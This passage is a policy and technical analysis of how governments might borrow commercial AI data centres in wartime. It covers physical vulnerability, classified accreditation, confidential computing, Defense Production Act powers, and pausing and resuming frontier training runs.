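An attacker could disable a data centre without hitting the chips, by striking the cooling units, generators or gas turbines that stand outdoors. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that losing some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. Fairwater's racks depend on a very large chiller plant, and at 140 kilowatts each they would have to shut down within minutes if cooling stopped.

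Electricity may be a greater weakness. Data centres usually have batteries that take over at once when the grid fails, and diesel generators that start soon afterwards. Microsoft left out both for the GPUs at Fairwater Atlanta, along with the second power cord that servers often have. It chose a site with reliable grid power, and says the site can achieve "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost". This means 99.99 per cent availability, or about 53 minutes of outage a year, for the cost of 99.9 per cent, which would allow almost nine hours.

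This is a sensible saving for training, because a run can restart from its last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every half hour, an outage would waste an average of 15 minutes of computing, plus the time to restart. Backup power for a hundred megawatts or more would be an expensive way to avoid that loss, since it would be used for less than an hour a year.

The same design is much worse for a service that commanders use during an attack. Even a one-second power cut would shut down every GPU. Reloading the model is quick, but the servers must first start up and check their hardware and network, which could take 15 minutes or more. Users would also lose their cached conversations. The 53 minutes is a peacetime figure. An enemy attacking the grid would choose when to strike, and replacing a large transformer can take years. The batteries Microsoft mentions at Fairwater smooth out swings in power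 use, and the company doesn't describe them as a backup.

A government could add backup power for part of a site. The 3,000 GPUs in the pessimistic estimate for Maven would fill 42 racks and draw about 6 megawatts before cooling. A few large diesel generators and some batteries could supply that. Electricians would still have to connect them to racks that have only one power feed, and the chillers and front-end network would also need backup.

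### One large site or many small ones

Another option is to run the service at two sites. If each has 99.99 per cent availability and they fail independently, both would be down at once for about a third of a second a year. But failures caused by an enemy are not independent, as AWS's customers in the UAE learned. The second site has to be far enough away, and its power grid separate enough, that one attack is unlikely to affect both.

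A critic of large data centres, quoted by ExecutiveGov, argues that concentrating computers creates single points of failure that China would try to destroy if it couldn't steal from them. Bisnow reports that Winter-Levy and the Foreign Policy Research Institute want governments to treat military strikes on US data centres as a serious and imminent threat.

There is a stronger case for calling the threat of attack serious than for calling it imminent. The UAE is a short drone flight from Iran, but Abilene, Texas, is more than 10,000 kilometres from China, and a missile attack there would risk nuclear war. Sabotage is more plausible than a missile attack. In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from the front. A similar attack on a data centre's chillers or substation would be no harder.

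Inference loses little when the racks are spread across many sites. The 42 racks could go to 14 sites, each with one rack for the unclassified network, one for the secret network and one for the top-secret network. Losing two sites would remove a seventh of the capacity, and the rest could keep running. Putting all 42 racks in one building would be cheaper to run and guard, but a single substation fire could shut them all down. However, using more sites would give a spy more places from which to steal the model.

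One big cluster is still better for training a very large model. It is also better for searching a huge archive quickly, because using several sites would mean splitting 20 petabytes between them. Both jobs can stop for a day and restart if a copy of the data or the latest checkpoint is stored elsewhere, so a borrowed training campus suits this work even without generators. If the government also ran its live targeting service there, it would need a second copy of the service running at another site before the first attack.

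## Classified data and emergency access to commercial clusters

A government could probably get the legal right to use a commercial cluster within weeks, but it would need months of work before it could put secret data there, which is longer than the 38-day air campaign against Iran. In May 2026, US spy agencies were short of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips while commercial clusters were running them in very large numbers. The agencies couldn't move their work to those clusters because the sites weren't approved to hold it. Preparing a few data halls before a war would avoid much of the delay, and some wartime work doesn't need to be secret.

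### What a site needs

The most sensitive intelligence has to stay inside a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building that meets a common government standard for walls, alarms and guards. Data classified as Secret can go into a somewhat simpler secure room. Officials check four main things before they grant accreditation. The times below are rough estimates, and the steps can overlap.

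| Requirement | What it means for a data hall | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | Solid walls up to the structural ceiling, barred ducts, alarms, guards close by, sometimes shielding against stray radio emissions | 6–18 months for a new or rebuilt hall |
| Cleared staff | A background check on everyone who works there without an escort | 2–6 months for secret, often longer for top secret |
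| Separate network | Its own switches and cables, no path to the internet, approved encryption on lines that leave the site | 1–6 months |
| Approved software | Security tests of operating systems, drivers, management tools and models, ending in an "authority to operate" | 3–18 months |

An AI data hall is awkward to adapt for classified work. Large cooling pipes and bundles of cable run through its walls. At a site like Abilene, engineers would also have to disconnect the military's hall from the network it shares with the other buildings. Cloud companies usually monitor and update their machines remotely. Once a hall has no internet connection, staff have to bring in each update on a disk and check it before installing it.

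Repairs are another problem because someone with clearance must stand beside any technician who lacks it. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a hall of 12,500 GPUs would have about six a day. Many need only a restart, but the others require a technician to open a rack.

Microsoft had finished building the data centres for its top-secret cloud by December 2020 and opened the service to customers in August 2021, eight months later. This gives an idea of the pace under favourable conditions, since the buildings were new and designed for classified data, and Microsoft already ran a cloud for secret work.

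The Senate Intelligence Committee notes in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that security clearances for new staff have become faster, but it shares government auditors' concerns that agencies' data on timing are unreliable. The committee also favours quicker clearances or one-off secret briefings for leading AI suppliers and researchers, so that the government can warn them about foreign threats. Many of the same people would be needed to run a borrowed cluster.

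### The chip shortage of May 2026

The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The administration also moved $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner. The CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies that use classified clouds had been unable to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT, which needed Grace Blackwell chips.

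The agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years for buildings that could house these chips. A Grace Blackwell rack needs liquid cooling and about 140 kilowatts, as much power as 14 ordinary eight-GPU servers. A classified hall with 5 megawatts to spare could power about 35 such racks, or 2,500 GPUs, but only after its owner installed liquid cooling.

The agencies run most of their classified AI on Amazon's cloud. Amazon announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government services in 2025, but even if Congress released the $9 billion at once, Amazon and other providers would need significant time to build new classified halls. The article also reports that companies can't quickly upgrade commercial data centres for classified work, because classified clouds are physically separate and have stricter security rules.

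This account is the most direct evidence against a fast wartime conversion. Much of it comes from unnamed current and former officials, some of whom may have wanted to help the budget request. But it is consistent with accreditation requirements, and it describes agencies that badly wanted the chips and had White House support.

The NSA got around part of the shortage by continuing to use Anthropic's Mythos model. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised this even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mythos runs more efficiently on the new chips but also works on the previous generation, so it is less clear that the newest ChatGPT strictly "required" Grace Blackwell. OpenAI may not have adapted ChatGPT to run well enough on the agencies' older machines.

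Contracts caused delays too. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon didn't cover the NSA, so the agency needed a separate deal as well as the chips. Anthropic was completing a classified contract with the government that would bar the use of its model on Americans' data. If the armed forces took over a cluster, they would need similar permission to run the owner's model on it, unless they brought their own model.

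At the $5.27 per GPU-hour that Anthropic pays SpaceX, $9 billion would rent about 195,000 GPUs for a year, and the $800 million would rent about 17,000. Classified capacity costs more, so the real numbers would be lower, but both are still well above the 3,000 GPUs in the pessimistic estimate for Maven during the Iran war. The agencies are evidently planning for much heavier use than Maven had, such as searching large stores of intercepted messages.

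### What Congress did next

Public documents don't show whether Congress granted the $9 billion. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its bill for the 2027 financial year in the summer, but nearly all the amounts are in a classified annex. The administration's published request for national intelligence was $81.9 billion, so $9 billion would be about 11 per cent of it. Eleven sections of the bill deal with AI, on subjects such as targeting, labels on AI output and the security of models, but none deals with buying chips.

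Congress has not passed a normal budget for the year either. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that in early September the president signed a stopgap law that keeps most programmes at 2026 levels until 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* explains that the Pentagon can't start new programmes or sign multiyear contracts unless this law makes an exception. Much of the intelligence budget passes through the Pentagon's, so the rule could delay a large new purchase of chips. The $800 million came from money Congress had already provided, so it was less exposed.

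### Owning capacity or renting it in a vault

The simplest remedy is for the government to own more classified computing. In May, Lehane of OpenAI asked Congress for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, buildings, power and technicians under government control. He compared it with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil.

OpenAI would benefit from a chip reserve, since the government would need models to run on the chips. The comparison with oil is also weak. Oil stored for ten years is as useful as new oil, but Nvidia releases a better chip almost every year, so the reserve's chips would need constant replacement. The reserve would also have to do useful work in peacetime to justify its cost. The Pentagon's planned AI Arsenal is a version of such a reserve and is still years from completion.

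Private companies can also put their equipment inside accredited sites. On 30 July 2026, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents GPUs to the largest AI developers, announced a partnership with the defence contractor Leidos. CoreWeave will run its platform inside SCIFs, while Leidos handles accreditation, secure design and cyber defence (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). This gives US intelligence agencies the same software that commercial developers use, run by people who know it well. But the chips have to be installed in the SCIFs, and CoreWeave's existing commercial clusters remain closed to secret data. The partnership therefore adds classified capacity but does not make those clusters convertible to classified use.

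Another idea is to make new commercial clusters secure from the start, though this wouldn't secure existing ones. The think tank IFP proposes "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about four times the power of Abilene. The government would help developers with energy and permits if they met its security requirements. IFP argues that a company that pays on its own for protection against China's best hackers risks falling behind its competitors. A cluster built this way wouldn't automatically qualify for secret data, but it would need less rebuilding than Abilene or Colossus 1.

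### Secret work on commercial GPUs

Major Katherine Carroll, a US Space Force officer and fellow at CSET, proposes that the military temporarily run classified work on GPUs in commercial data centres during an emergency. She makes the proposal in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), an opinion article for The Hill reproduced by QOSHE. Software would control who could read the data and ensure that nothing sensitive stayed behind. The government would define in advance what counts as an emergency.

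Carroll argues against relying on stockpiles because they may stand idle between crises, compete with commercial buyers for scarce chips, and still be too small for a war with China. She notes that companies invested an estimated $320 billion in AI hardware in 2025. The main obstacle to using commercial clusters for classified work is that current rules require government-controlled sites, while commercial data centres have weaker physical security and may employ foreign nationals.

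She points to Google Cloud as a precedent because it already uses software controls to protect sensitive government data. But that data is unclassified, and foreign intelligence services will spend far more to steal a war plan than a procurement file. The example shows that software controls are practical, but not that they are strong enough to protect classified data.

Carroll also expects commercial GPUs to cut the time needed to retrain a critical model from weeks to days. That is plausible for a large language model, but for an object detector, most of the delay comes from labelling and approval rather than training. She accepts that software controls are "not foolproof" but argues that the risk may be worth taking in a fast-moving crisis.

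### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is the technology that would have to support Carroll's proposal. It uses special hardware in the chips to keep data hidden from the owner of the machine. On an Nvidia GPU, it works roughly like this:

1. The server's main processor creates a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the server's owner can't read.
2. The GPU starts in a protected mode. It produces a report on its own settings and internal software, and signs the report with a secret key built into the chip.
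3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the report with a list of approved versions. This check is called attestation.
4. If the chip passes, the customer sends the key that unlocks the model and the data.
5. Data travels between the processor and the GPU in encrypted form. The GPU decrypts it and does the calculations inside its own package.

The slowdown from encryption depends on how much data has to leave the chip package. Nvidia measured about 4 gigabytes a second for encrypted traffic between the processor and an H100, less than a tenth of the normal speed. At that rate, a 10,000-token report would cross in a hundred-thousandth of a second. Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, found that the protection slowed typical language-model queries on an H100 by less than 7 per cent, and the largest models by almost nothing.

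Training slows down much more, because the GPUs have to exchange gradients. In the earlier example of a model with 2 trillion weights, each GPU sends 111 gigabytes per step. At 4 gigabytes a second, that would take 28 seconds instead of 1.1. Researchers at the University of Southern California measured training on four protected GPUs and found that each step took eight times as long on average, and almost 42 times as long in the worst case.

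Nvidia says its newer Blackwell GPUs run at nearly full speed in protected mode. But the company describes its Rubin rack as the first to protect data across a whole rack, which suggests that the GB200 racks at Abilene can't. An operator with older hardware could still serve a model that fits in one server, such as DeepSeek's V3 on eight of the H200s at Colossus 1.

### Attacks on confidential computing

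The known attacks are especially worrying for a borrowed cluster. In 2025, a group including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. They could then make an unprotected machine appear protected, and they showed that the method also undermined the protection of Nvidia GPUs.

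Attacks of this kind require opening the server, and Intel and AMD treat them as outside the scope of their products' protections. But technicians in commercial data centres open servers every day, and Carroll's plan relies on software because the government can't vouch for all of them. Confidential computing protects well against an administrator snooping through software, but less well against a spy who can open the server. The government might not need to rebuild the walls, but it would still need guards and cleared staff around the racks.

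Encryption also doesn't hide how busy the machines are. The owner can measure the power a hall draws and the amount of data entering it. If both triple one evening, someone may guess that an operation is about to start. The owner could also turn the machines off.

These weaknesses matter more the longer a secret has to last. The position of a mobile missile launcher may be worthless to the enemy after a few hours, so a commander could reasonably accept some risk to process it faster, but the name of an agent in a foreign ministry can stay sensitive for decades. The government could therefore allow tactical data that is only briefly sensitive on protected commercial GPUs, while keeping data about intelligence sources in a SCIF.

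### How long real changes have taken

Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is the closest public example of a large machine that began running a commercial language model for classified work. OpenAI and the laboratory announced their agreement at the end of January 2025, and the laboratory announced the launch seven months later, on 28 August. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, the generation before Grace Blackwell, so it is about the size of the pessimistic estimate for Maven.

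Because Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, it already had nearly everything that a commercial site lacks, including guards, cleared scientists and classified networks. Lehane presents Venado as proof that preparing capacity in advance lets the government use the latest models. But the model in his example is o3, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the laboratory announced the launch. Even a well-prepared site can fall a generation behind while its staff install and test a model.

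The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's models shows that changing software can take months even when the buildings stay the same. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's threat to blacklist the company became public in late February 2026. More than six months later, on 10 September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

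Michael also said that Maven had switched "months ago", so the most urgent systems moved faster than the average. Replacing a model that staff depend on is in some ways harder than installing one on an empty cluster, because their prompts and connected programs may stop working. But throughout the switch, the Pentagon could rely on accredited buildings, cleared users and working networks, all of which a commercial cluster would lack at the start.

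### Work that could stay unclassified

The delay matters only for work that has to be secret. During the chip shortage, the agencies could have run some problems on their unclassified networks, which use ordinary commercial data centres. But former intelligence officials told the New York Times that this might expose classified information. Often the data is harmless, but the questions an agency asks about it would reveal a secret. Anyone can buy a satellite picture of a Chinese port, but a list of the 12 ports that the US Navy is watching would be valuable to China.

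| Work | Can it run on an ordinary commercial cluster? | What has to stay elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Searching commercial satellite images | Mostly | The list of places that interest analysts |
| Finding flaws in open-source software for defence | Yes | Unrepaired flaws, behind strict access controls |
| Weather forecasts | Yes | The time and place of a planned operation |
| Translating foreign broadcasts and social media | Yes | Names of people under investigation |
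| Training a general model on public data | Yes | Later training on classified data |
| Personnel, maintenance and supply paperwork | Partly | Stocks of weapons and positions of units |
| Intercepted signals, target lists, war plans | No | Everything |

A large cluster can help analysts hide from its owner which places interest them. If they care about 12 ports, they can run the detector over every port in Asia, or over the entire 10 million square kilometres in the satellite example, which takes about half the capacity of one H200. They then send all the results to a classified network and look up the 12 ports there, so the owner learns only that someone searched the whole region.

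Information can move into classified systems much more easily than out of them. Engineers could train a model on public data at Abilene, copy its weights onto disks, scan the disks and carry them into a classified site. Anything leaving the site needs a review to make sure it contains no secrets. The commercial cluster could therefore do the heaviest computing, while a small accredited cluster handled the model's final adaptation and classified queries.

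Restrictions slow people down even on unclassified systems. One official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified chatbot service, or connect it to email. Other staff have built many agents there, so access probably varies. Loosening the rules for unclassified work might help more, and sooner, than adding GPUs.

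### Arranging access before a war

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommends that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud companies and other owners of computing infrastructure to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts* describes the plan as granting that access, but the plan only recommends negotiating it. The plan also calls for new technical standards for data centres that can resist attacks by the most capable foreign governments.

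There is little public sign of progress on the agreements. Carroll was still asking for such contracts in April 2026, and the Special Competitive Studies Project proposed something similar in August. In June, a member of Congress filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee that would have the Pentagon plan how to work with AI developers and "compute cluster providers" in an acute crisis. These proposals would make less sense if detailed agreements were already in place, although the Pentagon could have secret ones.

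The National Strategic Computing Reserve is a separate government effort that is older and slower. Officials published a blueprint for it in October 2021, after the COVID-19 consortium had shown what volunteers could do. According to NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, the reserve now has a pilot programme whose members include the Army, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. The members want computing resources and access rules ready before a crisis. NITRD lists two activities, a tabletop exercise with a report in December 2024 and a two-day workshop in March 2025.

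Carroll and the Special Competitive Studies Project both take the Civil Reserve Air Fleet as their model. Airlines promise aircraft and crews for emergencies, and in return can compete for the Pentagon's peacetime transport business. The military has called on the fleet for the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the 2021 evacuation from Kabul, when six airlines supplied 18 aircraft. The Project proposes that the government negotiate access to commercial data centres in the same way, then secure and certify them in peacetime so that they could switch to classified work in a war.

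A standby arrangement could be fairly cheap. Renting a hall of 12,500 GPUs for a year at Anthropic's rate would cost about $577 million. If the owner accepted a tenth of that to keep the hall available for the military, the government would pay about $58 million a year for access to four times the capacity in the pessimistic Maven estimate. It would pay the full rate only while it used the GPUs. The one-tenth fee is only an illustration, and an owner who had to interrupt a valuable training run might ask for much more.

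Certification makes a data hall harder than an airliner to switch between military and commercial use. An airliner can carry soldiers one day and tourists the next with little change, but a data hall that meets the rules for secret data stops meeting them once uncleared technicians and foreign customers use it. Keeping them out would protect the certification but remove much of the hall's commercial value.

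As a compromise, the owner could do the slow work in advance by building the walls, alarms and separate network connections to the required standard and keeping enough cleared technicians on staff. In a war, the technicians would disconnect the hall, install new storage drives and freshly checked software, and call in the inspectors. That might reduce the delay from many months to several weeks, though a rehearsal with real racks would give a better estimate.

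The owner would also need a plan for getting the hall back. GPU memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but storage drives keep theirs, and the military normally destroys drives that have held classified data. The contract should specify who pays to replace them.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

If the government had no agreement, it could use the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I of the act lets the president make companies accept federal contracts for materials and services, and put those contracts ahead of other work, if national defence requires it. Officials call these rated orders. If the Pentagon placed one for a hall at Colossus 1, SpaceX might have to serve the Pentagon before Anthropic, whatever notice period the two companies' contract contains.

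Cloud computing looks like a service under the act, but a company could dispute that in court. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February, officials threatened to invoke the act to get the company's models without its restrictions, then chose the supply-chain label instead.

A rated order gives the government priority over other customers, but the government still has to pay and the site needs accreditation. The Defense Production Act originally let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so the government can no longer use the act to take a cluster. Other laws allow the government to take over factories that refuse military orders in wartime, but it is doubtful whether a data centre counts as a factory.

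Title III of the act could help with preparation, because it lets the government subsidise companies that expand capacity for national defence. The government could pay the owner of a commercial cluster to build one hall to a SCIF's standard, but spending more than $50 million on a single shortage this way requires an act of Congress.

Congress has been renewing the Defense Production Act through short extensions. Most of the act lapsed in October 2025. Congress revived it in November until the end of January, then extended it to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the August text of the stopgap bill, moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. The final version, printed in the Congressional Record as *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027*, kept that division. President Trump invoked the act in October 2026 to increase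 oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Unless Congress acts again, most of the powers will end on 11 December.

If the Defense Production Act lapsed, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add a rating to existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. But they could arguably still place rated orders under a framework contract that already had a rating. The Pentagon could therefore prepare for a lapse by signing rated framework contracts with cluster owners while the act is in force, even if it ordered nothing at first.

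The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four permanent sections of the act, including two that could apply to commercial clusters. One protects companies from damages claims when they break other contracts to obey an order under the act. Another allows competing companies to make voluntary agreements with the government for national defence, with some protection from competition law. Cloud companies could use it to decide together whose data halls the military would use first.

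Congress is considering tighter limits. A House bill that passed committee 41–0 in April would extend the act for five years but allow priority orders only after a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A president at war with China could easily declare an emergency, but the change would matter more in the tense months beforehand, when the Pentagon might want to reserve a cluster without announcing a crisis. The bill had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. Another proposal, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would limit control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

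Critics think presidents already use the act too freely. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), published by the free-market Cato Institute, argues that the law has grown from a wartime measure into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Taking over GPUs during a major war would be much closer to the law's original purpose than the energy subsidies of recent years. But a government that used rated orders whenever its own data centres were late would make commercial computing contracts less reliable and have less reason to finish building those centres.

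## Stopping and resuming a training run

A developer can stop a large training run within minutes and lose almost no finished work. Hardware faults stop the biggest runs many times a day, so developers have plenty of practice restarting them. Resuming a run is riskier on different machines or with newer software, because the change can cause faults that don't produce an error message. If the cluster has held secret data, clearing the cluster takes much longer than restarting the run.

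### What a checkpoint holds

The weights are enough to serve a model but not to continue training it properly. The gradient from a single batch of text is noisy, so the training algorithm, called the optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. It uses the average of recent gradients to help decide which way to move the weight, and the average of their squares to help decide how far. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), this optimizer state makes up most of a checkpoint, and training can't restart successfully without it.

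A checkpoint also records the step number, the state of the random-number generators, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the run's place in the training data, so that the resumed run doesn't skip or repeat text. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run.

| Contents | Bytes per weight | For a trillion weights |
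|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB |
| Weights at 32 bits | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average gradient | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average squared gradient | 4 | 4 TB |
| Step, schedule, place in data, random state | almost none | almost none |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

Serving the same model takes only 1 terabyte at 8 bits per weight, or 2 at 16 bits.

Real checkpoints are close to this size. The software in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) saves 12 bytes per weight, leaving out the 16-bit weights because it can recreate them from the 32-bit ones. A checkpoint for a model with 166.7 billion weights took up 2.0 terabytes. Reflection, which develops open models, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that a checkpoint for Beam, which has 501 billion weights, took up 7.7 terabytes, or about 15 bytes per weight. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes saving two versions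 of a model, one of 923 gigabytes to resume training and one of about 225 gigabytes to serve it.

### What an orderly stop costs

In an orderly stop, the operator lets the current step finish, saves a checkpoint, checks that it loads and ends the job. The time to save 14 terabytes depends on where the data goes:

| Destination | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One fast solid-state drive | 3.5 GB/s | 67 minutes |
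| Shared storage of a 504-GPU cluster | 40 GB/s | 6 minutes |
| Another site, over a 100-gigabit line | 12.5 GB/s | 19 minutes |

The drive's speed comes from *BitSnap* (2025), and the shared storage's speed is an average that *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports for checkpoint saves. A site with 100,000 GPUs would normally have faster storage than either.

If the order to stop came without warning, the owner would have to go back to the last regular checkpoint. Reflection saved one every 250 steps, and so did the developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026). At six seconds a step, that is one every 25 minutes, so a sudden stop would waste about 12 minutes of work on average. For a loss of ten minutes on 100,000 GPUs, the calculation is:

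- Lost work: 100,000 GPUs × 1/6 hour = about 17,000 GPU-hours
- Whole run: 100,000 GPUs × 24 hours × 90 days = 216 million GPU-hours
- Share lost: 17,000 ÷ 216 million = 0.008 per cent

At the $5.27 per GPU-hour that Anthropic pays SpaceX, the lost work is worth about $88,000.

Some developers save checkpoints far more often. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can save one at every step and slows training by less than 1 per cent. It keeps the copies in the memory and on the local disks of other machines in the cluster. These copies survive a server failure, but the owner would lose them if the government took the whole hall. An owner who expects a takeover therefore needs a recent full checkpoint on separate storage.

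The operator also has to manage the drop in power. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of GPUs can change their power consumption at the same time when a job starts or shuts down. At Fairwater's 140 kilowatts per rack, 100,000 GPUs draw about 195 megawatts. Reducing that load over several minutes would strain the grid less than cutting it at once.

### How often runs stop already

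Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped every 2.8 hours on average. It was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times, and Meta stopped it another 47 times for maintenance or to change its settings or data. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) notes that useful training still took up more than 90 per cent of the time.

Later runs have had mixed results:

| Run | Accelerators | Interruptions | Time spent on useful training |
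|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 466 in 54 days | over 90% |
| ByteDance, model with over 70 billion weights | 9,600 | 175 in three months | up to 97% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | not published | 93% |
| Reflection, Beam | 6,144 | 103 in 22 days | 77% |
| Meta, older method | about 100,000 | not published | 44% |
| Meta, newer method | about 100,000 | not published | 80% |

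ByteDance's figure covers the incidents its system resolved, including 20 deliberate restarts to change code or data. Wan and colleagues also timed restarts on 16,384 GPUs. Ending the job and requesting all the machines again took almost 13 minutes, while changing the code in place took about one minute.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) is the source of the 44 per cent figure. With ordinary synchronous training, each failure stalled the whole cluster for about ten minutes. If those stalls caused all the lost time, the cluster failed roughly every 18 minutes. At that rate, an order to stop training so the military could use the cluster would add one interruption to the day's roughly 80. With Meta's newer method, only the copy of the model that was using the failed machine goes offline, and the stall lasts three minutes.

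Beam is the closest published case to a loan. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the run's 21.9 days and then resumed training. Useful training took up about 83 per cent of the remaining time, rising to 92 per cent in the last part of the run, after engineers had fixed several causes of delay.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* also shows that training stays slow after the first new step. The median restart reached that step in 9.7 minutes, but the GPUs took another 34 minutes to get back to 90 per cent of their normal speed. Reflection puts the total time lost to a typical restart at about an hour. If 100,000 GPUs did no useful work for an hour, the loss would be 100,000 GPU-hours, six times the lost work in the example above but still only 0.05 per cent of the run.

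These gaps lasted minutes or days. There seems to be no public account of a frontier run that resumed after a pause of several months, so the evidence about long pauses is indirect.

### Resuming on fewer or different chips

If the government takes only some of the chips, the run may not have to stop. Google's training system for Gemini 2.5 can drop a failed group of chips and continue with the rest. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the change takes tens of seconds, and training then runs at about 97 per cent of its usual rate until the missing group returns. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that the run used chips in several data centres. A developer with similar software could give up a quarter of its chips and keep training, though the last 60 days of a run would then take about 80.

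Resuming on a different number of chips means dividing the checkpoint differently. The Olmo-core software labels each piece with its position in the whole model, so a new group of machines can work out which pieces it needs. Its developers designed it to load checkpoints onto a different layout but haven't published a test of that. Reflection has done something similar, using five different layouts during Beam's reinforcement learning without losing any training state.

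The open research project Marin moved a whole training run to older chips. It started training its 32-billion-weight model on about 1,000 of Google's TPU v5p chips, which Google could take back at any time, much as a government with a right of priority could. In *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025), the developers call the withdrawals predictable and the recovery nearly automatic.

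When chips became scarce, Marin continued on three-quarters of its chips and cut the batch from 8,192 text sequences to 7,680 so that it would divide evenly by three. At step 21,010 of 192,000, it moved to a reserved group of older TPU v4 chips and restored the original batch size. The older chips needed only a small change to how the software saved memory.

An earlier Marin model, with 8 billion weights, also moved between two types of TPU partway through training. Marin kept the optimizer state, and the loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, rose only briefly. Marin attributes the rise to a change in the model's settings at about the same time.

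Both moves were between Google chips that run the same software, on clusters far smaller than Abilene. Moving from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs would also mean porting the training program. Even moving to a newer Nvidia chip can cause errors. When Reflection moved to the Blackwell generation, a widely used program for part of the calculation gave wrong results with an early version of its model, so Reflection changed the model's design. A developer halfway through a run can't easily change the design, and would have to repair the program or find a slower one that works.

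### Faults without an error message

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Amazon uses to check training software. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across five models and three training programs. In five of these, the software resumed a run without restoring items such as the learning-rate schedule, the place in the data or the optimizer's step count, and gave no error message.

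In one case, a missing step count made the resumed run's loss differ from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7 per cent. The losses of repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02 per cent.

The step count matters because the optimizer uses it to scale up two running averages, which start at zero and are too small at first. With common settings, it multiplies the average gradient by 10 at step 1 and the average squared gradient by 20, then divides the first by the square root of the second. If a mature run resumes with its count reset to 1, the first weight update is 10 ÷ √20 ≈ 2.2 times too large. The error fades within about ten steps, but the oversized updates will have changed the weights.

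Of the 61 problems, Wen and colleagues traced 27 to outside libraries that the training programs depend on. Other teams update these libraries on their own schedules, so a run that resumes after six months with current versions is effectively using a new program. The owner should therefore store the complete software with the checkpoint. Reflection already freezes its code for each run and packages it in advance. But frozen software may not support the new chips or drivers the run has to resume on, in which case engineers have to test the combination again.

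Software can also damage a checkpoint while writing it. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that the developers of a model with 120 billion weights couldn't read the checkpoint from step 3,009 and had to resume from step 2,909. They lost only 100 steps because they had an older copy. An owner leaving in a hurry should keep at least two checkpoints and load one of them as a test.

### Loss spikes

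Sometimes the loss jumps, and the model either recovers or gets steadily worse. *K2-Horizon* reports using a monitor that checks the recent losses every 30 minutes. If they look abnormal, the monitor restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble began.

Restoring a training run correctly shouldn't cause a loss spike by itself. *Checkmate* (2025) reports a small test in which researchers halted the training of an image-recognition model at every second step, 250 times in all. The model's loss was identical to that of an uninterrupted run.

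Returning to an earlier checkpoint doesn't help if the problem is in the model. Marin's larger model had frequent loss spikes, which became impossible to control at step 80,000, long after its last change of chips. The team rebuilt the optimizer state and resumed, but the spikes returned after a few thousand steps. Switching to a different optimizer also failed. The team then kept the weights from step 80,000 and added an operation to the model's design that limits extreme values. The loss recovered after about 10 billion of the 6.4 trillion tokens used for the finished model.

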